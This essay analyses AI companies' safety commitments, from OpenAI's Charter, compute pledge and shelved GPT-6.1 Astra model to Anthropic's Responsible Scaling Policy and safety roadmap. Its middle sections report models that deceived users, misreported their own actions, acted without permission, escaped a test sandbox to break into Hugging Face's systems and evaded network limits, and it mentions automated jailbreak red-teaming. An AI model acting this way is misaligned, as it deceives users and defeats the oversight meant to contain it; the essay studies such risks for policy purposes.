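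OpenAI can't rewrite these conditions by itself, and the officials on the other side can go to court, which makes the conditions firmer than anything in the Charter. They are also less ambitious, since they don't require OpenAI to step aside for anyone. Their effect will depend on how willing the committee is to use its veto. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed the committee as overseeing the company's safety decisions.

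### Two sets of principles

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which sets out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The Charter's promise to stop competing is not among them. In the closest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the Charter's promise in one way, because it doesn't require a rival to be ahead. But it is a prediction with no trigger, so OpenAI can't breach it.

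Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Yet the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, with its promise to step aside intact. *Our principles* doesn't mention the Charter, so it is unclear which of the two governs. Altman promised in the same post to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he didn't explain why the promise to step aside was missing.

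There is a reasonable case for dropping it. Altman argues that a small group of companies should not hold power over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Euronews, he had written earlier that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that nobody should have the ring. On this view, it is a bad idea for everyone to join the front-runner, even a careful one.

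Altman also defends revising plans in general. OpenAI once hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because it didn't know what the effects would be. Altman now calls that worry misplaced, but credits it with leading the company to release models in stages and learn from each one, much like the trial and error Popper advocated. He doesn't explain what OpenAI learned that made the promise to stop competing a mistake. OpenAI certainly had more to lose by keeping the promise, since it now had shareholders and a very large business. But it had put itself in that position by pressing ahead, and having more to lose is not evidence that racing had become safer.

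In November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits for all the leading developers, which would spread the burden the Charter had placed on OpenAI alone.

### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated $38 million to it, sued in August 2024 to enforce its founding promises. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into an $800 billion business. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer compared this to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit dismantled, according to Michigan Public (2026), and OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to give the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

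Musk's suit was based on the donations and OpenAI's nonprofit structure, not on the Charter's promise to stop competing. He had left OpenAI's board before it published the Charter. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the money had come without conditions, so there was no charitable trust to enforce.

After three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

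The dispute over when Musk should have sued OpenAI shows why long-range promises can be hard to enforce. OpenAI said he should have acted sooner, since the direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk said the breach was complete only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment from Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its profit cap. OpenAI was still describing the cap as in force that February, a month after announcing the investment. A company can move away from a promise in small steps over many years. Someone who sues at the first step can show little damage, but waiting until the last risks missing a deadline that ran from the first.

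OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict substantive and said Musk had saved up the claims to use against a competitor. Musk owned a rival company, xAI, by then. But no court has decided whether OpenAI's founding promises were enforceable or whether the company broke them.

Musk's side said it would appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal analysis, explains that Musk asked for a separate final judgment so the appeal could begin at once, but that the court had not issued one by early August. Antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending when the judge brought in a mediator in July, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. If the parties settle everything, the courts may never resolve the question about founding promises in this case.

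### A plan to solve alignment by 2027

OpenAI's other long-range plan had a deadline and a budget. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

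Developers train models partly by having people judge their answers. OpenAI expected this to stop working once models became much smarter than the people judging them. To solve this, it planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use huge amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

The automated researcher would have to be trustworthy. To train it, the team planned to have other AI systems help evaluate work that was too difficult for people to check. The team would also study how well this training carried over to tasks that people couldn't supervise. It would then check the trained model by searching automatically for bad behavior and for worrying patterns inside the model. As a last test, the team would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

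The introduction to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarizes the plan as building an automated alignment researcher and then using it "to solve the rest of the problem". The rest was probably the larger part, so the four-year date depended on discoveries OpenAI expected from a researcher it had not yet built, a kind of forecast Popper thought nobody could make.

OpenAI expected its research priorities to change substantially and admitted that success was not guaranteed. It also set itself a demanding standard, which was to convince other experts in machine learning and safety that the problem was solved. The deadline is therefore best understood as a public goal. But OpenAI had promised the computing power outright, and could deliver it however hard the science turned out to be.

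### What 20% meant

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "To date" suggests a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But the South China Morning Post reported the promise as a fifth of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of a much larger, growing total.

The timing was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team, who said nobody had given the team a formula. The promise could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year.

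The differences are large. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023 and that amount doubled annually, it would have 100, 200, 400 and 800 units in the four years, or 1,500 in all.

| Reading of the promise | Units over four years | Share of all OpenAI's compute in that time |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything, including later growth | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 level, every year | 80 | About 5% |
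| A fifth of the July 2023 level, spread over four years | 20 | About 1% |

Under the most generous reading, the researchers would get 15 times as much compute as under the least generous. The promise was also ambiguous about who would get the compute. OpenAI pledged it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, so the company could have counted work done elsewhere in OpenAI toward the pledge.

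### How the team ended

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its budget came from the company's ordinary allocation, which managers reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra capacity between reassessments, senior managers routinely refused. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

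Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 people, and moved the remaining members to other work. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

All of Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, their shares or both. They agree that the team never got close to the promised compute, which fits what Leike said publicly. Their accounts don't quite prove a breach, because OpenAI could still have been on schedule in May 2024 if it had meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year. That defense is less convincing because OpenAI did not offer it or respond to Kahn's questions.

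Quarterly budgeting probably caused much of the alignment team's compute shortage. Managers had to find the compute again every few months, when other teams had products to finish, and they could always tell themselves that the alignment team would get more later. The team also depended on Sutskever's influence. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who returned within days. Five sources said the shortage got worse after that. Another said it had existed from the beginning, which would make the internal feud a smaller part of the explanation.

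Outsiders had little chance of noticing any of this at the time. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares for criticizing the company, so an employee who knew that the compute wasn't arriving had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and promised to fix it.

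Altman and Brockman thanked Leike in their reply but described a different approach to safety. They wanted rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop" on the models OpenAI was building, with less emphasis on theoretical work for future ones. This view may have been convenient after the loss of the alignment team. But many critics of long-range planning would have recommended the same approach, and two years later a test of this kind stopped a release.

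### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

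Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off between staying within what the user has authorized and persisting when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at persisting, so OpenAI gave up a real improvement by holding it back, a day before its annual conference for software developers.

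The decision followed an incident in July, when two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted a major one on August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI wrote in August that many other projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

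On September 20, another model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

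None of these incidents involved a model's release to the public, so a strict release standard would not have prevented them. According to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Jain acknowledged that OpenAI applies an especially high bar when it ships a model to users. The training pauses deal more directly with what went wrong in July and September, as does OpenAI's new requirement that a model pass an alignment test before employees can use it.

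### Why this standard held

One explanation is that keeping it required little sacrifice. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market when it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next version, on November 17. The gap was seven weeks. By contrast, keeping the Charter's promise could have meant giving up the company's main business, and the Superalignment pledge, on the most generous reading, would have taken a fifth of its computing power for four years.

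OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, and a company about to sell shares has reason to avoid another scandal. OpenAI might therefore have held the model back even without a safety standard. But it had commercial reasons to release the model too, since it was better at finishing difficult tasks, which customers want, and a launch was planned for October. The standard probably changed the decision, but it is hard to be confident about how much.

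The design of the GPT-6.1 standard also helped. The safety team could compare the finished model with its predecessor, using evidence of what the model had just done. The Charter would instead require someone at OpenAI to forecast a rival's chances and then propose dismantling the company's own plans. The GPT-6.1 standard also applied when OpenAI already had to decide whether to release the model. If nobody approved the release, the model stayed internal, whereas inaction left the Superalignment team without compute.

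Outside pressure may have made the promise even easier to keep. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk had agreed. In the two-developer example, a developer keeps its promise more readily when it expects its rival to hold back too. OpenAI also faced some legal pressure. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a framework explaining how its practices matched California and European Union rules. The safety committee that the attorneys general insisted on could have blocked the release, but OpenAI's public explanation came from its safety staff, and there is no sign that the committee had to intervene.

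The comparison is also a little unfair to the older promises. OpenAI had tightened its alignment requirements only after July, so this standard was weeks old when it stopped GPT-6.1. The people who had set it were still there and remembered why. The Charter had been online for eight years, during which OpenAI's business changed and most of its founders left.

OpenAI can still loosen its standards. In its safety framework, quoted by AI News, the company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI did not face that situation with GPT-6.1. A harder test would be a popular model that fails only on a danger customers never see, just after a competitor has released a better one.

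## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic promised to hold models back over dangers that most customers would never see, such as terrorists stealing a model and using it to make a biological weapon. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework any frontier developer published. Anthropic never announced a pause under the policy, and it dropped the promise before the most demanding parts could apply.

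### How the policy worked in 2023

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 1 was for models that obviously couldn't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Level 2 was for the best models of the time, which might offer some information about biological weapons but not reliably enough to be useful. A model reached Level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

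Anthropic promised two kinds of safeguards for Level 3 models. Before training one, it would tighten security until terrorists and criminals were unlikely to be able to steal the model and even a government would have to spend heavily to do so. Before release, leading experts would spend dozens of hours trying to get dangerous help from the model, and Anthropic would release it only if they failed.

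Anthropic wrote that this scheme "implies that we commit to pause" training or delay releases whenever its models outpaced its safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford to pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement for the British government, called the pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy, which Anthropic said it was adopting unilaterally.

To avoid crossing a capability threshold by accident, Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and every time their effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that level were 600 units, the warning would come at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger the warning, but it would be tested again by 396 units,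 still well short of 600.

If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could design a new test if the old one had been too cautious. Otherwise, it would not resume training until it had defined the next level and put the required security in place.

Anthropic left Level 4 and everything above it undefined because it thought any definition written in 2023 would soon be out of date. It promised to write the Level 4 tests before it trained a Level 3 model. Popper would probably have approved, since nobody in 2023 knew what the models of 2026 would be like. But this also left the most demanding part of the promise for later, when a strict definition of Level 4 might stop the company's next model.

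### How the escape clause widened

The 2023 escape clause was narrow. Anthropic could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. The clause did not cover competition from ordinary companies. Anthropic wrote in a footnote about when a model could move down a level that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

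Version 2.0 came close to reversing that in October 2024. Under a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. But it would not have to consult a government first, and the catastrophe no longer had to be imminent.

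On the same day, in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. People who read only the announcement would not have known that the promise now depended on competitors. Some close readers noticed the footnote, and *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison posted on a forum that month, quoted it.

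Anthropic loosened other parts of its policy, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In 2024 it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and removed the sixfold buffer. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. In May 2025 it decided that Level 3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model.

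Anthropic probably made some of these changes because of what it had learned. In its log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and failing to design the tests in one domain around the buffer. It said the short interval had led to rushed testing, and that nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to set a precise buffer. The change on employee theft is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that weapons misuse would more likely come from many users getting around a released model's safeguards than from theft by a few insiders. That is plausible, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first put Level 3 safeguards into effect, just as the stricter requirement was about to apply.

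### What the policy achieved

In a post explaining the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) described the Level 3 safeguards as the policy's main success. The company activated them in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its newest model would help people with basic technical training build weapons. The most important of these safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers to block content about chemical and biological weapons.

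Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. Many departments had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked. A public commitment gave people with other priorities a reason to help. Karnofsky helped invent policies of this kind, so he isn't neutral, but he gave this account while arguing for removing the pause.

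If he is right, the policy did bind Anthropic, because the company accepted burdens it would otherwise have avoided. These weren't enormous, and Anthropic described them as reasonable.

Anthropic also credits the policy with influencing others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months, and several governments now require developers to publish one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with similar frameworks. But Stelling and colleagues found non-binding wording in most of them, which shows that the format was easier to copy than the promise to pause.

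### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which contains no general promise to pause. Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change.

Anthropic found it much harder than it expected to tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and its main example was biological weapons. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of laboratory work to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

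Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act as well. But it had little clear evidence to show them, and politicians were increasingly interested in competitiveness and economic growth.

Finally, Anthropic doubted that any company could build the safeguards for the highest levels on its own. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND found that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

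All three reasons reflected a worry about competitors. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the two-developer example, this is the case where A pauses alone and gets the worst result. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

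The ambiguity of the biological test results was new information, and Anthropic's trouble with it was mainly a failure of foresight. But ambiguity alone didn't make the pause unworkable. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. It did so in May 2025. The ambiguous results mostly weakened its case for asking others to do the same.

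Anthropic was much less surprised that it could not build the strongest safeguards alone. It wrote in 2026 that it had recognized from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. It had consulted the researchers who wrote the RAND report while drafting version 1.0. In 2023 it was betting that governments would have stepped in by the time it needed those safeguards, but its original promise to pause was not conditional on their doing so.

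Another threshold in the old policy applied once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. Anthropic still addressed the subject by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

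### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plans | Recommendations for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as those of Level 3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
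| Help well-resourced teams make new and worse ones | Extend the same safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for these teams, which probably requires security against state-backed thieves |
| Sabotage important work that people trust it to do | Report on the model's behavior, monitoring and overall risk | Make a strong argument that it won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
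| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue the security and monitoring goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and publish the results | Make a strong argument that no user, employee or AI system will cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic still promises to pause in two narrow cases, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. It will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and will keep delaying until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk and it has not. The first promise applies only when Anthropic is well ahead, unlike the OpenAI Charter's promise, which applied only when OpenAI was behind. A lead of a few months in a close race would probably not qualify.

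In an assessment for the institute GovAI, the researchers Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could lower if competitors didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and adds more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two arrangements could in theory lead to the same decisions, but Anthropic will often be unsure what its competitors are doing. That uncertainty would have favored keeping the strict safeguards under the old policy, but it favors going ahead under the new one.

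Anthropic does have to explain itself more often. It promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the dangers that competitors create anyway, it must describe what it knows about them and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's public mission, must then approve the report. But Anthropic has to bring in an outside reviewer only when a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and its public version omits important information.

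Later versions have not restored the general promise. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, a freedom any company has. Version 3.2 gave the Trust more say over outside reviews, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still states that the company cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

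The threshold for automating AI research is also far higher than the one Anthropic removed in February, which required a model to replace only an entry-level researcher. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation.

### Karnofsky's case against hard commitments

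Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it since February 2025. He argues that the promise to pause was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, perhaps for years, and the public would benefit little if competitors carried on. Karnofsky felt that staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that models were not yet dangerous, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision as a result, but he didn't want to rely on that continuing.

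When a company interprets its own test results under an if-then commitment, a larger penalty for finding a danger gives it more reason not to find one. This is a serious objection to any such commitment. One remedy is to reduce the penalty, as Anthropic did. Another is to have someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic says no well-established organizations do this kind of review yet.

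Karnofsky also thinks that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Staff could imagine succeeding at blocking questions about weapons, and they worked hard at it. They didn't put the same effort into protecting models from the best state hackers, because that seemed too far out of reach. He would have preferred people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a company does wrong whenever it loosens a commitment.

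### The charge of broken trust

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep the promise, but he still thinks the company broke a promise. He argues that people had relied on the policy when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it, and that Anthropic benefited from their trust.

There is good evidence that Anthropic's staff encouraged this trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, told a critic online that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He says he meant only that Anthropic had stated the conditions clearly, not that it could never change them. Drake Thomas, another employee, supports the new version of the policy but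 thinks that Anthropic and many of its staff, himself included, made the early commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement that deserves criticism.

Karnofsky wants people to judge revisions on their merits. Mowshowitz's best argument against this is that little except public anger enforces a voluntary promise. If everyone considers only whether a change makes sense at the time, the company can break its promise without consequence, so people have little reason to believe it in the first place, as in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example. Karnofsky could correctly answer that anger at every revision also protects bad rules. But a company can reduce the anger by saying clearly at the beginning when it would give up a promise, and Anthropic put its condition in a footnote.

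Mowshowitz also points out that the change went beyond the old escape clause. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold or was about to, but now it is willing to be the first to pass one. He thinks the public can expect more from stands a company takes immediately, such as Anthropic's confrontation with the Department of War, than from promises to take a stand later.

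Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. In their view, a company that can't build the required safeguards in time has three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, because a company that plans to use the clause has a reason to understate how much its own models add to the danger. They already doubted that Anthropic would have paused.

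Even so, they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without publishing more in return. They would have liked Anthropic to make more promises it could keep alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also argue that if the real obstacle is competition, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for an industry slowdown was a step in that direction.

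Other critics were less forgiving because they had seen something similar before. Ruben Bloom recalls Anthropic employees saying in 2022 that people should worry less about the company because it was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Bloom says the scaling policy became the new reason when Anthropic abandoned that commitment. Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic may never have strictly promised to stay behind the frontier, but says it should have known that many people believed it had, and he sees no sign that anyone corrected them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

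### Whether a revisable promise can bind

Some defenders of the change say Anthropic gave up nothing real, because it had always been able to revise the policy. Version 1.0 included a procedure for updates, and Anthropic called the policy a living document. Williams and Freund note that after the escape clause widened, all of the commitments were conditional in principle.

This argument would apply equally to laws, which legislatures can repeal but which still change what people do in the meantime. A revisable promise can bind a developer if changing it is slow or embarrassing enough, and Anthropic's promise did bind it up to a point. The company built the Level 3 safeguards when it could have rewritten the requirement, and Karnofsky needed a year to get the promise changed. He also described the promise as putting pressure on staff, which it could not have done if it had never constrained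 anyone.

Anthropic had also written in 2023 that most revisions to its policy would be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting the tests, and that it would substantially loosen the policy only in an extreme emergency. In 2026 it removed the central promise through the ordinary update procedure, without claiming an emergency.

The policy bound Anthropic to safeguards it could afford, but not to the pause, which might have lost the company its place among the leading developers. Anthropic gave up the promise before any of its models had reached the higher thresholds, which was more honest than waiting until a finished model had crossed one. But it also means nobody can know whether Anthropic would have paused, which was the test people had cared about most.

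### Who can change the policy

Under versions 2.0 and 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the Trust has no veto over the text. Since version 3.2, the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. These powers affect how well outsiders can see the risks, but they don't let the Trust stop the board from removing a promise.

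The Trust's main power is to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic designed the Trust so that its trustees have no financial stake in the company, which should make them less tempted than investors to give up safeguards for faster releases.

The trustees' power to replace directors is poorly suited to protecting a particular promise. If the chief executive proposed dropping a safeguard because it was too expensive, the trustees could replace the directors who agreed, but that would be a drastic response to a change in a safety document. The directors could also approve the change before the trustees acted. Mowshowitz thinks it is better to have the Trust than not, but he sees little reason to rely on it, given its membership and Anthropic's past conduct.

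## Anthropic's safety roadmap of dated public goals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and began publishing a list of safety goals, which it calls its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). The first version had eight goals in security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, with target dates from April 2026 to July 2027.

Anthropic's safety roadmap sets dated public goals, but the company doesn't promise to meet them. Its scaling policy requires it only to keep a roadmap, report on its progress and set new goals when it achieves the old ones. Anthropic can also change the goals, though it says it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. The public version of the roadmap omits some details that might help attackers or competitors. Full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read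 the whole text.

### Why Anthropic expected deadlines to help

Anthropic hoped that a public date would be a "forcing function", something that makes people do a job they would otherwise put off. Better security may require researchers to give up convenient tools, or a product team to lend engineers to a project that brings in no customers.

Anthropic based this hope on its experience with the Level 3 safeguards. But the old policy required those safeguards before a model could launch. A department that delayed the classifiers could have delayed the launch, so even people who cared only about revenue had a reason to finish them. If Anthropic misses a roadmap goal, it can still release its next model on time. It mainly risks embarrassment, since, as Williams and Freund write, falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company. The Level 3 experience is therefore weaker evidence for the roadmap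 than Anthropic suggests.

Karnofsky worried that the threat of a pause put staff under pressure to conclude that all was well. A milder penalty, such as having to acknowledge a missed goal in a paragraph on the company's website, gives them less reason to hide the miss.

### What happened to each goal

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or changed. The table below combines that archive with the roadmap as it stood on November 24, 2026, and includes four goals that Anthropic added after February.

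| Original goal | Target date | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three unconventional "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | None | Met; Anthropic chose two projects and set a goal for each |
| Write an internal report on data retention, then set a new goal or announce that there won't be one | April 1, 2026 | None | Met on March 29, with no follow-up goal |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, and estimate costs and timelines (added in April) | May 15, 2026 | Postponed to September 30 | Met in part by the new date |
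| Build a prototype that can prove which model produced an output (added in April) | September 30, 2026 | Renamed in October, without the word "provable" | Met |
| Publish ambitious proposals for managing AI risks worldwide | July 1, 2026 | None | Met, in Anthropic's view; replaced by two new policy goals |
| Check training data and models systematically against Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Reworded on July 10 | Met in part; retired on October 19 |
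| Find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all its bug bounty participants together | January 1, 2027 | None | Met early, on October 6 |
| Investigate misuse of its products with little or no human involvement | January 1, 2027 | None | Open |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats | January 1, 2027 | None | Open |
| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Two areas added on October 19 | Open |
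| Propose how governments can support evaluators embedded in AI companies (added in October) | December 15, 2026 | None | Open |
| Propose policies on the pace of AI development, or explain why not (added in October) | January 15, 2027 | None | Open |

Of the seven goals Anthropic has closed, five look met and two look partly met. The clearest success is the red-teaming goal. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders a bounty for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its safeguards should block. It built an automated system to look for jailbreaks and compared it with the bounty entries on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

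Anthropic had said in February that it was only moderately confident of achieving this. The comparison is imperfect because hundreds of people together might find a wider variety of attacks than appears in the best entry on each question. Anthropic also hoped better red-teaming would help it stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers, but beating bounty hunters doesn't show that its classifiers can withstand a hostile government.

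The data-retention goal was much easier. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic doesn't retain their data, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic finished its internal report on these agreements three days early. In its summary of the goal, it had said it would use the report to set new roadmap goals. The detailed version also allowed it to announce that it wouldn't set any, and it did so on May 5. It explained that it was already working on a major project to change its practices for certain future models. Anthropic met the requirements of the detailed version, but outsiders can't judge the report's quality because they can't read it.

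### The postponed security prototype

One of the two moonshot projects was a small-scale model of how Anthropic would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and strict physical controls. The first phase was due on May 15. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to September 30 so that the people involved could work on its longer list of ordinary security improvements. Anthropic had also become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible in the next one to two years.

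By October, Anthropic had built a prototype to test how much extreme security would slow its work, listed the controls it needed and started to introduce them. It was also planning to run some models in isolated environments soon. But it had done little about physical security, so it said only that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal.

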